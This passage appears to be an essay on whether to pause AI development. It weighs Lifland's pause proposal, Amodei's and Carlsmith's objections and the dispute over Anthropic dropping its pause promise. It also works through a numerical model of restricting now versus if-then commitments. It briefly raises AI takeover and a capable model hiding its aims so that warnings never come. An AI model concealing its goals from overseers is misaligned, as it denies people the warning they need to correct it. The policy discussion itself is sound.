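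By 1 December, Lifland was calling for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two countries would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead, while trying to slow China down.

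Lifland thinks the risk can become very small only after many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead. In August the group estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. This was longer than the lead in capability, which was four to eight months, because much of China's progress came from copying American models and methods. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of companies' computing power from January 2027 would also gain about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more lasting. The proposal therefore depends heavily on an international agreement.

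Dario Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that the technology's benefits are great. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, describes other ways restraint could backfire. An international system strong enough to stop AI development might concentrate power dangerously. Progress, such as better algorithms, could also build up during a pause and reach an unprepared society all at once when the pause ended.

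Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, still thinks governments should try hard to "build the brakes", meaning the ability to restrain AI if stronger evidence shows it is necessary. Many people at AI companies seem to agree, since more than 1,000 employees of the leading ones signed a letter in 2026 asking the US government to support work on the tools for slowing development. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* reads the letter as a case for building that option, not as a demand to stop at once. A government that plans to decide later also needs the option, because otherwise it could do little with new evidence.

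### Would a pause in 2023 have been better?

The strongest historical argument against restricting early came up in the debate over Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. A defender of the policy argued that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than pausing when Anthropic's original policy implied. The earlier pause, on this argument, would have deprived researchers of years of work on more capable models and left the world knowing less about AI, while barely reducing catastrophic risk.

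The point about research is persuasive. Much of the evidence about deception, evaluation awareness and alignment training comes from models that did not exist in 2023, and those models did not cause a catastrophe. But the comparison assumes that the later pause would have happened, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to keep it. A critic in the same debate replied that a short pause would have been useful mainly because it would have made later ones more likely. The defender answered that advocates of an immediate pause had made even less political progress than advocates of evaluations and safeguards. That seems right about 2023 to early 2026, but it is weak evidence about whether a pause is worth having now that models are much more capable.

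### An example in which the timing of the warning matters

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe unless someone restricts it. The catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. A restriction does 10 units of harm through lost products and research, and always prevents the catastrophe if it starts in time. Let w be the chance that a clear warning arrives in time if the danger is real.

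Restricting now costs 10 whether or not the danger is real.

A commitment leads to a restriction after a timely warning and fails after a late one. Assume that it also produces a false alarm one time in ten when there is no danger. Its expected cost is

0.2 × [10w + 100(1 − w)] + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 20.8 − 18w.

People who decide later avoid the false alarms, but assume that they argue for so long that they act on only half of the timely warnings. Their expected cost is

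0.2 × [0.5w × 10 + (1 − 0.5w) × 100] = 20 − 9w.

| Chance of a timely warning | Commit in advance | Decide later | Restrict now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15.4 | 17.3 | **10** |
| 60% | **10** | 14.6 | **10** |
| 90% | **4.6** | 11.9 | 10 |

Restricting now is best if the chance of a timely warning is below 60 percent, and committing in advance is best if it is higher. If the developer would keep its promise only 70 percent of the time, committing is better only if the chance of a timely warning is above 84 percent.

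The best choice also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and how likely the danger is to be real. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, which someone worried about extinction might consider far too low, a commitment is better than restricting now only when the chance of a timely warning is above 96 percent. If the loss is still 100 but the danger has only a 2 percent chance of being real, deciding later is best however reliable the warning is, because the commitment's false alarms would cause more loss than its extra protection would prevent.

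Suppose instead that the danger is 20 percent likely but any restriction fails half the time, perhaps because a foreign rival carries on. If w is the chance of a timely warning, the expected loss is 20 from restricting now, 20.8 − 8w from the commitment and 20 − 4w from deciding later. Restricting now is never the best choice if a timely warning is possible, and the commitment is best if the chance of one is above 20 percent.

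The example leaves out anything people learn while they wait. If more capable models help researchers solve the problem, this omission makes restricting now look better than it should. The example also assumes that everyone recognises the warning. Warnings about alignment are rarely so clear, and they may never come if a capable model hides its aims.

### What people on each side believe

Much of the disagreement is about whether there has already been enough warning to act. Westover thinks the Hugging Face incident and the companies' poor security are enough to show that development at full speed is unsafe. Anyone who agrees would think a sensible if-then commitment would already have been triggered, and would now require the same action as restricting immediately. Someone who sees the same incidents as faults that engineers can fix will want to keep testing.

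People also disagree about how hard it would be to restart AI development. Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that regulating AI too much would do very little harm compared with regulating it too little, and that a society which stopped would be unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. wolajacy (2026) believes, in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, that a pause would frighten investors and probably bring on an AI winter, a long period of little funding and slow progress. On that view, the harm from a restriction could be far more than 10, because never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. A pause might well frighten investors, but that seems more likely to delay AI development by years than to end it permanently.

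How long the safety work will take matters more. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI's help, so he would consider a brief, last-minute halt far too short. Amodei thinks careful choices can make the risk very small, which makes a slower pace with good safeguards look sufficient. Gan's model offers some support for a middle course. In it, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under a more hopeful starting assumption, without delaying any capability. But those figures depend on how much safety research is assumed to achieve, which Lifland and Amodei disagree about.

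Someone can also prefer one policy in an ideal world and support another in this one. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky described an ideal pause that would end once it was clear how to progress a little further with negligible catastrophic risk, then resume before anyone went beyond that point. He thought this cycle might reasonably last for decades. It resembles a series of if-then commitments in which development stops by default. It would require governments to enforce the stops and scientists to reliably recognise early signs of danger.
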